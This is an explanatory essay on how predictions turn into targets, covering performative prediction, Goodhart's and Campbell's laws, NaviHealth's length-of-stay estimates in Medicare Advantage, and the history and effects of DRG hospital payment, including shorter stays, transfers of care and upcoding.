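# When a model's predictions become targets for the behavior they predict

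## What does it mean for a prediction to become a target?

Organizations fit statistical models to past cases to predict things like how many days a patient will spend in a nursing home or how long a delivery will take. A prediction becomes a target when somebody asks people to make it come true. From then on, the model partly shapes the outcomes the organization records, and those records later become the data for the next model. Machine learning researchers call the general phenomenon performative prediction, and hospitals have experienced a version of it since the 1980s.

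Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, describe a 2023 case at NaviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays on behalf of insurers. A man in his 80s was in a nursing home with a broken shoulder. He also had heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. A case manager answered a series of questions about him on a screen, such as how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, and within minutes the software estimated his length of stay at 17 days. It had compared him with similar patients in a database of 6 million people, so the estimate was roughly the average stay of patients who resembled him on the points in the questionnaire.

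Suppose a model predicts that a man will need 17 days of daily nursing. His insurer can tell his family, so they know roughly when he will need someone at home. It can have a clinician examine him around day 15 and use the findings to decide whether he still needs daily nursing. Or it can stop paying on day 17, so that the same prediction determines when his coverage ends, whether or not he still needs care.

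NaviHealth's algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. According to her medical notes from that month, she could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed thousands of dollars.

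NaviHealth denies that its tool decides coverage. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a company spokesperson described the predictions as "estimates only", for use in planning a patient's discharge. The company's website advertised that its predictive technology helped health plans cut the cost of unnecessary care. The same 17-day prediction can fit both descriptions. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program that covered these patients, told Ross and Herman that a plan may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end care on the basis of that prediction alone.

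### Prediction, norm, target and quota

Suppose the model predicted 17 days for the man with the broken shoulder, and he turns out to need 25. A *prediction* is a model's estimate of what will happen, made without any instruction that it should happen. As long as 17 is only a prediction, the eight-day gap is the model's error. Models are often wrong about individual people, and whoever maintains this one may want to know.

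A *norm* is a statistic of past cases that somebody applies as the standard for new ones. Since 17 is already close to an average of past stays, a reviewer can make it a norm just by asking why this man needs longer than people like him did. The reviewer is then treating the eight days as a fact about him that someone has to explain. This can be reasonable, because an unusually long stay is sometimes a sign that a nursing home is slow to discharge a patient it is being paid to keep. But the average includes people who stayed longer, and some of them were sicker than any questionnaire could register.

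A *target* is a value that someone asks people to reach. If a manager tells the case manager to get the man home by day 17, the eight days become a shortfall in the case manager's work. A *quota* is a target enforced with pay, discipline, penalties or refusal of payment. Under a quota, someone bears the consequences of the eight days, whether that is the nursing home, the family who get the bill, or the employee. Ross and Herman report that internal documents set a goal for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the days projected, though UnitedHealth Group, NaviHealth's owner, says it is false that the company gives staff incentives to use the tool to deny care.

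A prediction can become a target through a change in a job description, a contract or a payment rule, without any change to the software. An auditor who examined only the code and the training data would find the same model whether people used its prediction of 17 to inform a family or to end a payment.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Forecasts about people, unlike weather forecasts, often affect what they predict, either because people hear them and react or because somebody with power over the outcome acts on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Papers in this field often call that outcome "the target", which here does not mean a value that someone asks people to reach. The paper gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default for a loan applicant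 and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes statements such as "I promise", which make a promise rather than describe one.

A prediction can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), an overview of the field, gives an everyday example of each. In the *self-fulfilling* case, a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. In the *self-negating* case, a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

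A prediction can lead people to act in ways that make it false or make it true, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. Hospitals use models to estimate which patients are likely to return soon after discharge. If a high estimate prompts staff to follow up with a patient, and the follow-up works, the patient stays well and the prediction turns out wrong. Other models estimate the chance that a patient will die. If a high estimate leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of that decision, and the prediction turns out right. Ranking the two models by accuracy in these cases would favor the mortality model, even though its prediction may have hastened a death.

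A predicted discharge date that an insurer enforces is self-fulfilling too, though not quite in the original sense. The sociologist Robert Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, and the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) quotes the definition, in which a *false* belief provokes new behavior that makes the belief true. Merton's example was a bank run. The prediction of day 17 may not have been false, since the man might have gone home that day even if nobody had predicted it. Once payment stops on day 17 and he leaves, his record is the same whether or not the prediction was originally false, which is a large part of why any harm is hard to see.

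### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Long before machine learning, people observed that measures become less reliable when they are used to manage. Two statements of this observation from the 1970s are still named after their authors.

Goodhart's law comes from *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper that Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published it the following year. *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (Goodhart, 2006) gives the law as "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." When Goodhart wrote the 1975 paper, central banks had begun to set targets for the growth of the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country tended to pick the one that had tracked national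 income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between these measures and national income had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had picked.

Most people know Goodhart's law in a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person retrospective reposted by a banking blog, attributes that sentence to Marilyn Strathern in 1997 and describes Goodhart's original remark as a humorous throwaway line with only limited observation behind it. Strathern's wording is about a measure going bad, while Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, so applying his to predictions means asking which relationship will break down.

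Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programs, arrived at a related law at about the same time. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Where departments were under pressure to raise the rate, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, many of which somebody else had probably committed. These deals made the clearance rate less accurate and the sentences less just.

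The second half of Campbell's law bears most on a length of stay. Days in a nursing home are fairly hard to fake, since a patient is either in the bed or not, so people who need the count to be 17 will mostly have to change the stay itself.

Kehrenberg and colleagues warn against treating performative prediction as just another name for Goodhart's law. People usually associate the law with manipulating a measure, as when a loan applicant rearranges their finances to get a better score from the bank's model. But drivers can make a road recommendation wrong without manipulating anything, because the road clogs when they follow the advice.

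### When the target is the model's own output

The central bankers Goodhart described controlled a measure of money in the hope of controlling inflation. Inflation was measured separately, so they could see when the target failed. If the only check on a predicted length of stay is to compare predicted days with actual days, it won't reveal a similar failure, because the people working to the target are changing the actual days.

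Suppose a model predicts a 17-day stay for each of ten patients. Left to recover at their own pace, they would stay 11, 13, 14, 16, 17, 17, 18, 19, 21 and 24 days. The average is 17, and the model is off by an average of 2.8 days per patient. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 and everyone still there goes home, the four longest stays shrink to 17 days and the average error falls to 1.4 days. The error halves without any change to the model, only because four patients leave before they have recovered. The average stay also falls, to 15.6 days, and somebody will fit the next model to these records.

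So the prediction and the outcome match more closely here, although a quick reading of Goodhart's law would suggest the opposite. The relationship between the number of days and the patient's recovery breaks down instead, and that relationship was the reason to predict the number of days.

That relationship was never perfect. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay "is not some biological variable". It also depends on whether a patient has family to help, whether the home has stairs and whether the money has run out. Because someone decides when a stay ends, a predicted length of stay is unusually easy to hit, unlike a predicted blood pressure. An insurer that has the prediction and pays the bill has a good deal of say in that decision.

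Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to be good at prediction when predictions influence outcomes: learning, which means finding patterns in the world as it stands, and steering, which means pushing the world toward a state in which the predictions have smaller errors. A low error rate can result from either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, however strongly the predictions influence the data, and adds that the predictions which achieve this are often undesirable. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish a good use of a model from a bad one. For the nursing home patients, one would have to look at something the target does not directly control, such as whether they could manage the stairs when they left or were back in hospital a week later.

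### Medicare, and who gains from a short stay

Whether anyone wants to push a stay toward a predicted number depends on who pays for the extra days. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals, doctors and nursing homes directly. People entitled to Medicare can instead join a Medicare Advantage plan run by a private insurer. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, adjusted for health, and the insurer pays for care out of that. By 2023, more than 31 million people belonged to these plans. Ross and Herman note that the plans offer lower premiums and that insurers have more latitude to refuse services.

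The man with the broken shoulder was receiving post-acute care, which is care after a hospital stay, in a nursing or rehabilitation facility or at home. Under traditional Medicare, a patient who has spent three days in hospital is typically entitled to up to 100 days in a nursing home. Medicare pays the home by the day, so the home gains from a long stay. For decades, many homes kept patients as long as they could and sometimes billed for care that nobody needed. A Medicare Advantage insurer gains from a short stay, because its income for each member is fixed and each further day adds to its costs. So does a company like NaviHealth, which offered to manage a member's care for the first 60 to 90 days after hospital and share in any savings.

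The patient's interest doesn't reliably match either side's. Most people would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is also lower, and an earlier discharge is better for someone who has recovered. It is worse for someone who can't yet get to the bathroom alone, though the insurer saves the same amount. The average length of stay therefore can't show on its own whether a drop reflects less waste or less care.

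Hospital payment offers unusually good evidence on this question. Under a 1983 law, Medicare began paying hospitals a fixed sum per case based on diagnosis-related groups (DRGs), which are classes of cases that tend to need similar resources. Many other countries later adopted similar systems. Researchers can draw on four decades of experience, with records of how long patients stayed, how many died and how many were readmitted.

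## How did a statistical model of hospital stays become a payment rule?

DRGs began as a way to predict how long patients would stay in hospital. Robert Fetter, who taught management at Yale, and John Thompson, who taught public health there, started work on them with colleagues in the late 1960s. According to ZIM (2008), a Swiss reference site on patient classification, physicians at Yale's hospital had asked for a utilization review program to check whether patients needed the hospital care they were getting. Bentley and Butler (1980), in *Describing and Paying Hospitals*, explain that the researchers wanted an expected stay for each kind of patient, so that reviewers could concentrate on unusual cases. *Variability of nursing care by APR-DRG and by severity of illness*, a study of nine Belgian hospitals, reports that Fetter later said the original work had nothing to do with prospective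 payment, in which the rate is fixed in advance, whatever the individual case costs.

### Norms as checkpoints

In the early 1970s, Medicare paid hospitals most of what they spent on its patients, so a hospital lost little by keeping someone an extra week. In 1972 Congress authorized local physicians' organizations to check whether the hospital care that public programs paid for was necessary. To help with such reviews, Medicare published *Length of Stay by Diagnosis*, which gave the mean, median and percentiles of older patients' stays in 1971 for selected diagnoses and operations.

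A federal regulation still in force, reproduced by CustomsMobile, describes how a hospital's review committee can use such norms. The committee looks up how long patients of similar age and diagnosis stay in the region, then sets a date for its first review of whether the patient should remain. That date should normally be no later than the median stay, though the committee can choose a later one. If the median for pneumonia is eight days, about half of pneumonia patients will, by definition, still be in hospital on day 8. The norm determines when a reviewer checks whether a patient still needs a hospital bed, but the reviewer must decide based on the patient's condition.

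### Splitting cases to reduce variance

Reviewers' existing figures divided patients too finely to give reliable expected stays. One list had 350 diagnostic groups, which its publisher subdivided by age, surgery and number of diagnoses into as many as 7,000 categories, many with very few patients. The Yale group wanted fewer, larger classes of patients with similar lengths of stay.

Clinicians first sorted thousands of diagnosis codes into 83 major diagnostic categories, such as pneumonia or urinary stones. The researchers then used a program called AUTOGRP to divide each category further. For each characteristic in the patients' records, such as age, secondary diagnosis or type of surgery, the program looked for the division that left the least variation in length of stay within the resulting groups.

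Suppose eight pneumonia patients stay 3, 4, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10 and 14 days, an average of 7. The variation is the sum of their squared distances from that average: 16 + 9 + 9 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 9 + 49 = 100. Suppose also that the four patients with the shortest stays are under 65 and the other four are older. The younger patients average 4 days, and their squared distances from 4 total 2. The older patients average 10 days, and their squared distances from 10 total 26. Splitting the patients by age therefore reduces the sum from 100 to 28, so age explains 72% of the variation. If a split into men and women gives averages of 7.5 and 6.5 days, the sum drops only to 98, and sex explains 2%. The program would therefore rank age above sex.

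The share of variation explained is 1 − Σ(*y* − *m_g*)² / Σ(*y* − *m*)², where *y* is a patient's stay, *m* is the average stay of all patients and *m_g* is the average stay in the patient's group. The group average also serves as a prediction. Before the split, the best guess for any of the eight patients was 7 days, and after it the best guess is 4 or 10 days, depending on the patient's age. Statisticians now call this kind of model a regression tree.

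The researchers could then split each group again. They stopped when a group had fewer than 100 patients, or when no characteristic reduced the unexplained variation by at least 1%. They also overruled the program when its groups made no medical sense. *Case Mix Measures*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, includes Yale's account of how 1,425 stays for urinary stones became four DRGs. Type of surgery explained the most variation, about 42%, so the researchers separated patients who had no surgery, a minor procedure or a major one. Among the patients without surgery, the program's best split used the specific secondary diagnosis and would have removed 22.7% of the remaining variation. But two of its four groups had only 50 and 18 patients, and the secondary diagnoses covered 105 codes with no apparent clinical pattern. The researchers instead asked only whether a patient had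 any secondary diagnosis, which removed just 6.3% of the variation but produced groups that physicians could understand. The four DRGs had average stays of 3.3, 5.3, 6.4 and 15.0 days.

Fetter, Shin and colleagues presented the full set of 383 groups in *Case mix definition by diagnosis-related groups* (1980). Accounts differ on how much data they used. Bentley and Butler give over a million patient records from Connecticut and New Jersey, while the congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Diagnosis Related Groups (DRGs) and the Medicare Program* (1983) gives about 500,000, mostly from New Jersey. The researchers excluded patients who had died or had extremely long stays, because they wanted to describe typical patients.

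The model was based on how long hospitals had kept patients, not how long patients had needed to stay. If hospitals kept stone patients over the weekend because no surgeon was available until Monday, those days went into the average. In 1980, Bentley and Butler listed this among the disadvantages of DRGs, which reflected past use of hospital days and set no standard for what should happen.

By then many government programs required a newer system of diagnosis codes, ICD-9-CM, so the Yale group rebuilt the DRGs to fit it. The new set came out in early 1982 and had 467 groups and little in common with the old one. The researchers worked from a national sample this time and began with 23 categories, most of them organ systems. Panels of physicians and other experts made the decisions, using the reduction in variance as an aid. The original set had put all heart attack patients into one group,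 and the panels divided them into patients who died, survivors with cardiovascular complications and survivors without them. Nobody knows for certain which group a patient belongs to until the stay is over, so hospitals assign the DRG after discharge. Anyone estimating the stay of a patient still in the hospital has to guess the group first.

### From New Jersey to Medicare

Fetter and colleagues had suggested several uses for their groups, including utilization review, hospital budgeting and prospective payment. Payers wanted to use such a measure to turn a prediction into a norm. Bentley and Butler observed that payers were looking for "normative standards for hospitals", while hospitals hoped the measure would justify their higher costs.

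New Jersey passed a law in 1978 to pay hospitals a set price per case. Twenty-six hospitals began billing by DRG in May 1980, and every hospital in the state did so by October 1982. The price combined a hospital's own average cost for a DRG with the statewide average. Where costs within a DRG varied a lot, the formula gave more weight to the hospital's own figures. This makes sense because an average is a poor guide when cases differ widely. OTA pointed out that if treatment became more uniform across the state, later prices would depend more on the statewide average.

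Medicare's spending on inpatient care grew from about $3 billion in 1967 to more than $33 billion in 1982. Congress enacted prospective payment by diagnosis-related group (DRG) in April 1983, and Medicare began to phase it in that October. *DRG Payment and the Use of Medical Technology* notes that DRG payment went from an experiment in a handful of hospitals to national policy in three years. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) judged DRGs the best measure available for the purpose, but warned that nobody had adequately evaluated how well they indicated the resources patients needed.

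### How Medicare calculates the payment

Suppose a 78-year-old woman goes into hospital with pneumonia and goes home after ten days. With invented figures, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Hospital staff code her diagnoses and any procedures, and software uses the codes to assign her case to a DRG.
2. Each DRG has a relative weight, which compares the average cost of its cases with the average cost of all cases. Hers is 1.5, so a case like hers typically costs half as much again as the average case.
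3. The base rate is the payment for a case with a weight of 1. The national rate is $7,000, of which $5,000 covers labor. Local wages are 20% above the national level, so the labor part rises to $6,000 and this hospital's base rate is $8,000. Multiplying by the weight gives $12,000.
4. If her care turns out to be exceptionally expensive, Medicare adds an outlier payment, which covers part of the hospital's loss.
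5. Each year Medicare recalculates the weights from more recent cases, a step known as recalibration. If pneumonia becomes cheaper to treat and nothing else changes, its weight goes down.

OTA considered regular recalibration essential because costs change as medicine does. Recalibration changes the prices of DRGs relative to one another. Medicare updates the base rate separately, mainly to account for inflation in hospitals' staff and supply costs.

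### From a fixed price to a discharge date

This calculation doesn't set a discharge date for the woman, and the hospital receives the same $12,000 whether she goes home after 7 days or 12. OTA expected physicians to restrain hospitals, because physicians make the decisions about care and have "financial, ethical, and legal reasons to practice high-quality medicine".

A manager can work out from the price how long a patient can stay before the hospital loses money. *Should children's hospitals have special consideration in reimbursement policy?* (Long, Dreachslin and Fisher, 1986) describes the incentive: a hospital makes a surplus when a case costs less than the price and a deficit when it costs more. If a pneumonia case costs $3,000 for tests and initial treatment, plus $900 a day, a hospital paid $12,000 breaks even on day 10.

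The four older patients in the earlier example stayed 7, 9, 10 and 14 days. On these figures, the hospital gains $2,700 on the 7-day patient and $900 on the 9-day patient, breaks even on the 10-day patient and loses $3,600 on the 14-day patient. It breaks even over all four, as the payment system intends, because the gains on short stays cover the losses on long ones. But a manager reviewing a list of current patients may notice mainly the one who is losing the hospital money. If that patient goes home on day 10, the hospital avoids the $3,600 loss.

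If every hospital did the same, the group's average stay would drop from 10 days to 9 and its average cost from $12,000 to $11,100. Recalibration would then lower the price to about $11,100 if nothing else changed, and a 10-day stay, which used to break even, would lose the hospital $900.

Medicare publishes average stays for each DRG, so managers don't have to derive a date themselves. Hospitals often use one of these averages, the geometric mean length of stay. For four patients, it is the fourth root of the product of their stays. If they stayed 7, 9, 10 and 14 days, the geometric mean is 9.7 days, slightly below the ordinary average of 10. If the last patient had stayed 34 days, the ordinary average would have risen to 15, but the geometric mean only to 12.1.

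The geometric mean gives long stays less weight, which is useful because a few of them can be extremely long. *A Method for Constructing Case-Mix Indexes* (Shachtman, Snapinn and colleagues, 1986) analyzed about 170,000 adult patients at 338 hospitals, whose stays averaged 9.4 days but ran as high as 360. Medicare uses the geometric mean to set a daily rate for some patients whom a hospital transfers early. As a discharge target, the geometric mean is stricter than it looks because it is lower than the ordinary average unless all stays are identical, so a hospital could often break even with stays longer than the target.

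RACmonitor's trade article *The Myth of Length of Stay, Revisited* says that hospital executives in 1983 believed a hospital made a profit if a patient left before the DRG's expected stay was up. The article calls this assumption "egregiously flawed", since stays became shorter over the years while the cost of the resources that hospitals used remained steady. Spreading a patient's costs evenly over the stay can overstate the saving from an early discharge. The 10-day pneumonia patient costs $1,200 a day on average, but sending her home a day early saves only $900, because the tests at the start cost the same either way.

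The new payment system also changed who had a reason to question a long stay. At hospitals under prospective payment, outside reviewers assess the need for a continued stay only for "day outliers", patients whose stays are unusually long, according to a current regulation in CustomsMobile's *Use of norms and criteria*. For everyone else, the hospital now has its own financial reason to ask whether the patient should still be there.

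### The case for paying the average

The best argument for this kind of payment appeared two years after Congress adopted it. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, considered how a regulator should set prices for local monopolies. If the regulator pays each firm whatever it spends, the firm has little reason to spend less. To set a lower price, the regulator would need to know how cheaply the firm could operate, and the firm knows that better. Shleifer proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms.

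Suppose three identical hospitals treat the same kind of case for $9,000, $10,000 and $11,000, and the regulator pays each one the average cost of the other two. They receive $10,500, $10,000 and $9,500, so the cheapest hospital makes $1,500 per case and the most expensive loses $1,500. Because a hospital's own costs don't affect its price, it keeps every dollar it saves and has a reason to make any saving worth the effort. As all three cut their costs, their prices fall too. Shleifer showed that in equilibrium each firm cuts costs by the socially efficient amount, and that the regulator only has to observe what firms spend. He described Medicare's DRG payment as very similar to this scheme.

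Medicare does not fit the argument exactly, since its base rate does not follow hospitals' average costs from year to year. A more serious problem is that the argument works only if hospitals save money by finding cheaper ways to provide the same care. They can also save by providing less care, which lowers the average cost that sets everyone's price without making hospitals more efficient. *Yardstick Competition when Quality is Endogenous* raises this objection. It accepts that prospective payment gives hospitals strong reasons to save, but argues that the effect on quality depends on the prices the regulator sets, and that Shleifer's method does not solve that problem.

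OTA had already concluded in 1983 that Medicare would need quality checks to counter the incentive to discharge patients inappropriately. *Searching for the Best Yardstick* (2023) examines a later program that withholds 2% of Medicare's payments to hospitals, an estimated $1.9 billion in fiscal year 2021, and redistributes the money according to how the hospitals compare on quality of care.

Shleifer's result also requires comparable firms, though it extends to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. Medicare uses DRGs to adjust for differences between patients. If patients in the same DRG need very different amounts of care, a hospital can look inefficient when it is losing money because its patients need more care.

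### How much the groups left unexplained

The four urinary-stone groups left 57% of the variation in stays unexplained, even in the data the researchers used to build them. In one group, patients stayed 5.3 days on average, with a standard deviation of 5.0, so a ten-day stay was not very unusual. Fetter considered a group uniform enough if its standard deviation was smaller than its mean, so this group just passed.

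Medicare's own cases showed a similar spread. In 1979 data, the standard deviation of costs within a DRG ranged from about 0.2 to 1.5 times the mean, and the 467 new groups did not appear more uniform than the old 383. OTA also cited a sample of patients from 12 common DRGs in New Jersey, in which 13.6% stayed more than twice the average for their group. Shachtman and colleagues found that broad diagnostic categories explained 18.5% of the variation in a rescaled measure of length of stay, and 22.8% once they added whether the patient had surgery. Most of the variation remained unexplained, though DRGs are finer than these categories and should explain more.

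Later findings on how well DRGs explain costs vary by field. In *The effectiveness of the neonatal diagnosis-related group scheme*, Montefiori, Pasquarella and Petralia (2020) studied 243 newborns with respiratory distress at one Italian hospital and found that costs within a single DRG ranged from €267 to €265,669. *DRGKB*, a database of research on DRG systems worldwide, includes 29 pieces of evidence that DRGs explain costs poorly, but also some studies that found little variation within groups.

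Much of this variation may not matter to a hospital's budget. If it is mostly chance, a hospital with hundreds of patients in a DRG will have enough cheap cases to offset the expensive ones. This is less reliable when a DRG has few patients, and Bentley and Butler described a hospital with about 16,000 admissions in 1977 where only 20 DRGs had at least thirty cases. Systematic differences do not average out. At one New York teaching hospital, patients over 65 stayed about 50% longer than younger patients in the same DRG, so a hospital with an older population could exceed the average every year without being wasteful.

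In the pneumonia example, $12,000 per case covers the total cost of treating all four patients, including the one who needs 14 days. The hospital can offset the cost of her stay with the shorter ones, but that doesn't help her if she has to leave on day 10.

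## What did hospitals do once the average governed their income?

A hospital that receives $12,000 for a pneumonia patient, whatever her care costs, can improve its finances by sending her home sooner, moving her to a nursing home to finish recovering, recording an extra diagnosis that puts her in a better-paid DRG, or trying to attract patients who will recover faster. These responses have different effects on the records Medicare uses to calculate its next prices.

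### Fewer days in hospital

Medicare's fixed price took effect in October 1983, so most stays that year fell under the old rules, and comparing 1983 with later years gives a rough before and after. Latta and Helbing did this in *Medicare short-stay hospital services by diagnosis-related groups*, using a 20% sample of Medicare's hospital records. The average stay fell from 9.8 days in 1983 to 8.7 in 1985, then rose to 8.9 in 1988. The drop was larger for several common conditions.

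| Average stay in days | 1983 | 1985 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare patients | 9.8 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Stroke | 15.1 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Heart attack without cardiovascular complications | 11.9 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Pneumonia with complications | 10.9 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Heart failure | 10.1 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Between 1983 and 1985, stays became longer in only about a tenth of DRGs, but over the next three years they did so in about half. Most of the shortening therefore came right after the prices changed, as one would expect if hospitals were responding to the change.

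The overall average understates how much stays shortened, because the mix of patients also changed. In 1983, hospitals admitted about 439,000 Medicare patients for lens surgery, mostly for cataracts, and these patients stayed 2.5 days on average. By 1988 there were fewer than 27,000 such admissions, probably because surgeons were doing most of these operations as outpatient procedures. Losing so many short stays pushed the average up. Excluding lens surgery patients, the average fell from about 10.1 days to 8.9, a drop of 1.2 days instead of 0.9. Total Medicare admissions also fell, from 11.5 million in 1983 to 10.3 million in 1988. Fewer admissions and shorter stays together cut total hospital days by about 19%.

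Still, a before-and-after comparison can't show how long patients would have stayed if Medicare had kept paying hospitals' costs. Estimating that would ideally use a place that did not change its payment system. Switzerland offers a close substitute, because its cantons moved to DRG payment at different times before a national system began in 2012. Busato and von Below (2010), in *The implementation of DRG-based hospital reimbursement in Switzerland*, divided the country into 86 areas based on where patients went to hospital and followed those areas from 2003 to 2007.

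In areas without DRG payment, the average hospital stay fell by 14.3%, from 8.91 days to 7.63. In areas with DRG payment, it rose by 2.5%, from 7.34 days to 7.52, so the two averages ended up almost equal. Busato and von Below concluded that shorter stays do not necessarily result from DRGs, and suggested that general economic pressure on health care may matter more.

The rise in average stay in the DRG areas probably doesn't mean that DRG payment made stays longer. Only 8 areas had DRG payment in 2003, and 26 had it by 2007, so the first and last averages cover different sets of areas. Between 2004 and 2005, eight areas joined the DRG group and its average rose from 7.03 days to 7.64, even though the national average fell. Most likely, the new areas already had longer stays. A better test would compare stays in each area before and after it switched.

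The national figure avoids this problem. Swiss stays fell by 13.3% in four years, although areas with DRG payment never accounted for more than 30% of hospitalizations. Hospitals can evidently shorten stays a good deal without DRGs, so the payment system can't be credited with every day saved in a country that adopted it. The American drop is harder to explain without DRGs because it was so abrupt. Stays fell by 1.1 days in two years and then rose slightly, whereas the Swiss average declined every year.

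### Days moved elsewhere

Suppose the pneumonia patient, who would have gone home after 10 days, instead leaves on day 7 for a nursing home and spends 8 days there. The hospital saves $2,700, because it avoids three days of care at $900 a day. Medicare still pays the hospital $12,000 and may now pay the nursing home as well. The patient receives 15 days of care, but the hospital's record shows only 7, so her case looks efficient from that record alone.

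Hip fractures show how large this shift could be, since many older patients need weeks of help before they can walk safely. *The Care of Elderly Patients with Hip Fracture* (Fitzgerald, Moore and Dittus, 1988) compared patients at one large community hospital before and after prospective payment. The average hospital stay fell from 21.9 days to 12.6, while the share of patients who went on to a nursing home rose from 38% to 60%. These figures come from a single hospital, but Latta and Helbing found a similar reduction in stays nationwide for a related DRG, fractures of the thigh bone. The average stay for those patients fell by 8.4 days, or 39%, between 1983 and 1988.

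Medicare eventually changed its rules to discourage hospitals from moving patients out early. From October 1998, if a patient in one of ten DRGs left early for post-acute care, Medicare treated the case as a transfer and paid the hospital a daily rate, based on the geometric mean stay, up to the full price. A hospital that moved a patient out very early therefore no longer received the full price.

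Hospitals can also move a case out of the inpatient system, as they did with cataracts. Medicare admissions for carpal tunnel surgery, a minor operation on the wrist, fell from 13,700 to 1,555 between 1983 and 1988. In Switzerland between 2004 and 2007, inpatient care relative to care in doctors' practices fell by 10% in areas with DRG payment and rose by 2% elsewhere, though here too areas were changing groups. Busato and von Below had no data on hospitals' own outpatient departments, so the actual shift may have been larger.

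Not all of this was evasion, since few people want to spend two nights in hospital after a cataract operation. But anyone planning the next year's prices now has inpatient records for a different group of patients. If the easier cases leave, the remaining patients are sicker on average, so the average stay can lengthen even if hospitals have not become slower.

### Recording the patient differently

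A hospital can raise its income without changing anyone's treatment, because it supplies the diagnoses that determine the DRG. *DRG Creep* (Simborg, 1981) warned of this two years before Congress adopted the system for Medicare. Simborg used the phrase to mean deliberately and systematically changing how a hospital reports its patients to bring in more money.

Some change in reporting was bound to happen, and some of it was useful. While Medicare paid hospitals' costs, leaving out a secondary diagnosis made little difference to anyone's budget. Once secondary diagnoses affected how much Medicare paid, hospitals had a reason to record them more completely. A rise in reported illness could therefore reflect sicker patients, more complete records or exaggerated diagnoses.

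Hsia and colleagues (1988) audited diagnoses from October 1984 to March 1985. According to Latta and Helbing's summary, they found the wrong DRG in 20.8% of cases, and 61.7% of those errors favored the hospital financially. Earlier studies had found that errors helped and hurt hospitals equally often, as one would expect from carelessness. The imbalance is good evidence that the payment system affected coding, though it doesn't prove fraud in any particular case.

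Medicare caused some of the largest changes. One DRG, a miscellaneous category called "other factors influencing health status", had about 150,000 cases in 1983. Of the nearly 450 diagnoses listed under it, Medicare considered only about 50 suitable as the main reason for a hospital stay. It programmed the grouping software to reject the others, cut the category's relative weight, and had reviewers check every case. By 1988 only 5,365 cases remained. The rest had moved to other DRGs, and Latta and Helbing note that hospitals gained financially from moving the more resource-intensive ones.

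A change in the rules for 1988 made a cleaner test possible. Many DRGs came in pairs, a higher-paying one for patients with complications and a lower-paying one for patients without them. Until then, patients over 69 went into the higher-paying group even without complications. Medicare removed the age criterion, which changed the definitions of about 185 DRGs, 39% of the total. The group for pneumonia patients without complications grew from 20,340 cases in 1985 to 83,085 in 1988, largely because it now included older patients who would previously have been in the other group.

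From then on, only a recorded complication could put an older patient in the better-paid group. The price difference between the two groups also widened, by more for some conditions than for others. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used this variation to study the reform, which affected the prices of 43% of Medicare admissions. The share of patients in the better-paid group rose more where the price difference had widened more, and for-profit hospitals responded especially strongly. Patients getting sicker would not obviously explain why recorded complications followed the price differences. Dafny also found little sign that hospitals treated these patients more intensively, so it is hard to argue that the extra money paid for extra care.

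In machine learning terms, shorter stays change the outcomes the model learns from, while recoding changes its inputs, the diagnoses and procedures. If the pneumonia patient goes home on day 7 instead of day 10, her inputs are the same but her outcome has changed, so retraining lowers the prediction for patients like her. If a coder adds a complication to her record, she still stays ten days and costs the same, but the model now classifies her differently.

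Recoding a patient can lower the average cost of both groups in a pair. Suppose three patients without complications cost $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000, and three with complications cost $11,000, $12,000 and $13,000. The payer sets each group's price at its average cost, $8,000 and $12,000, so the six patients bring in $60,000, exactly what they cost. If a hospital then records a complication for the $10,000 patient, its income at those prices rises to $64,000. But the cheaper group has lost its most expensive patient, and the more expensive group has gained one who costs less than the rest. When the payer recalculates, the averages fall to $7,000 and $11,500.

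At the new prices, the hospital that recoded gets $60,000 again. Another hospital with the same six patients that did not recode gets only $55,500. It has to recode or lose $4,500, although neither hospital has changed its care. This assumes that the payer sets each price equal to the average cost and that the first hospital's records dominate that average. Medicare's method is more complicated, but a hospital that codes less aggressively than the others faces the same problem under it.

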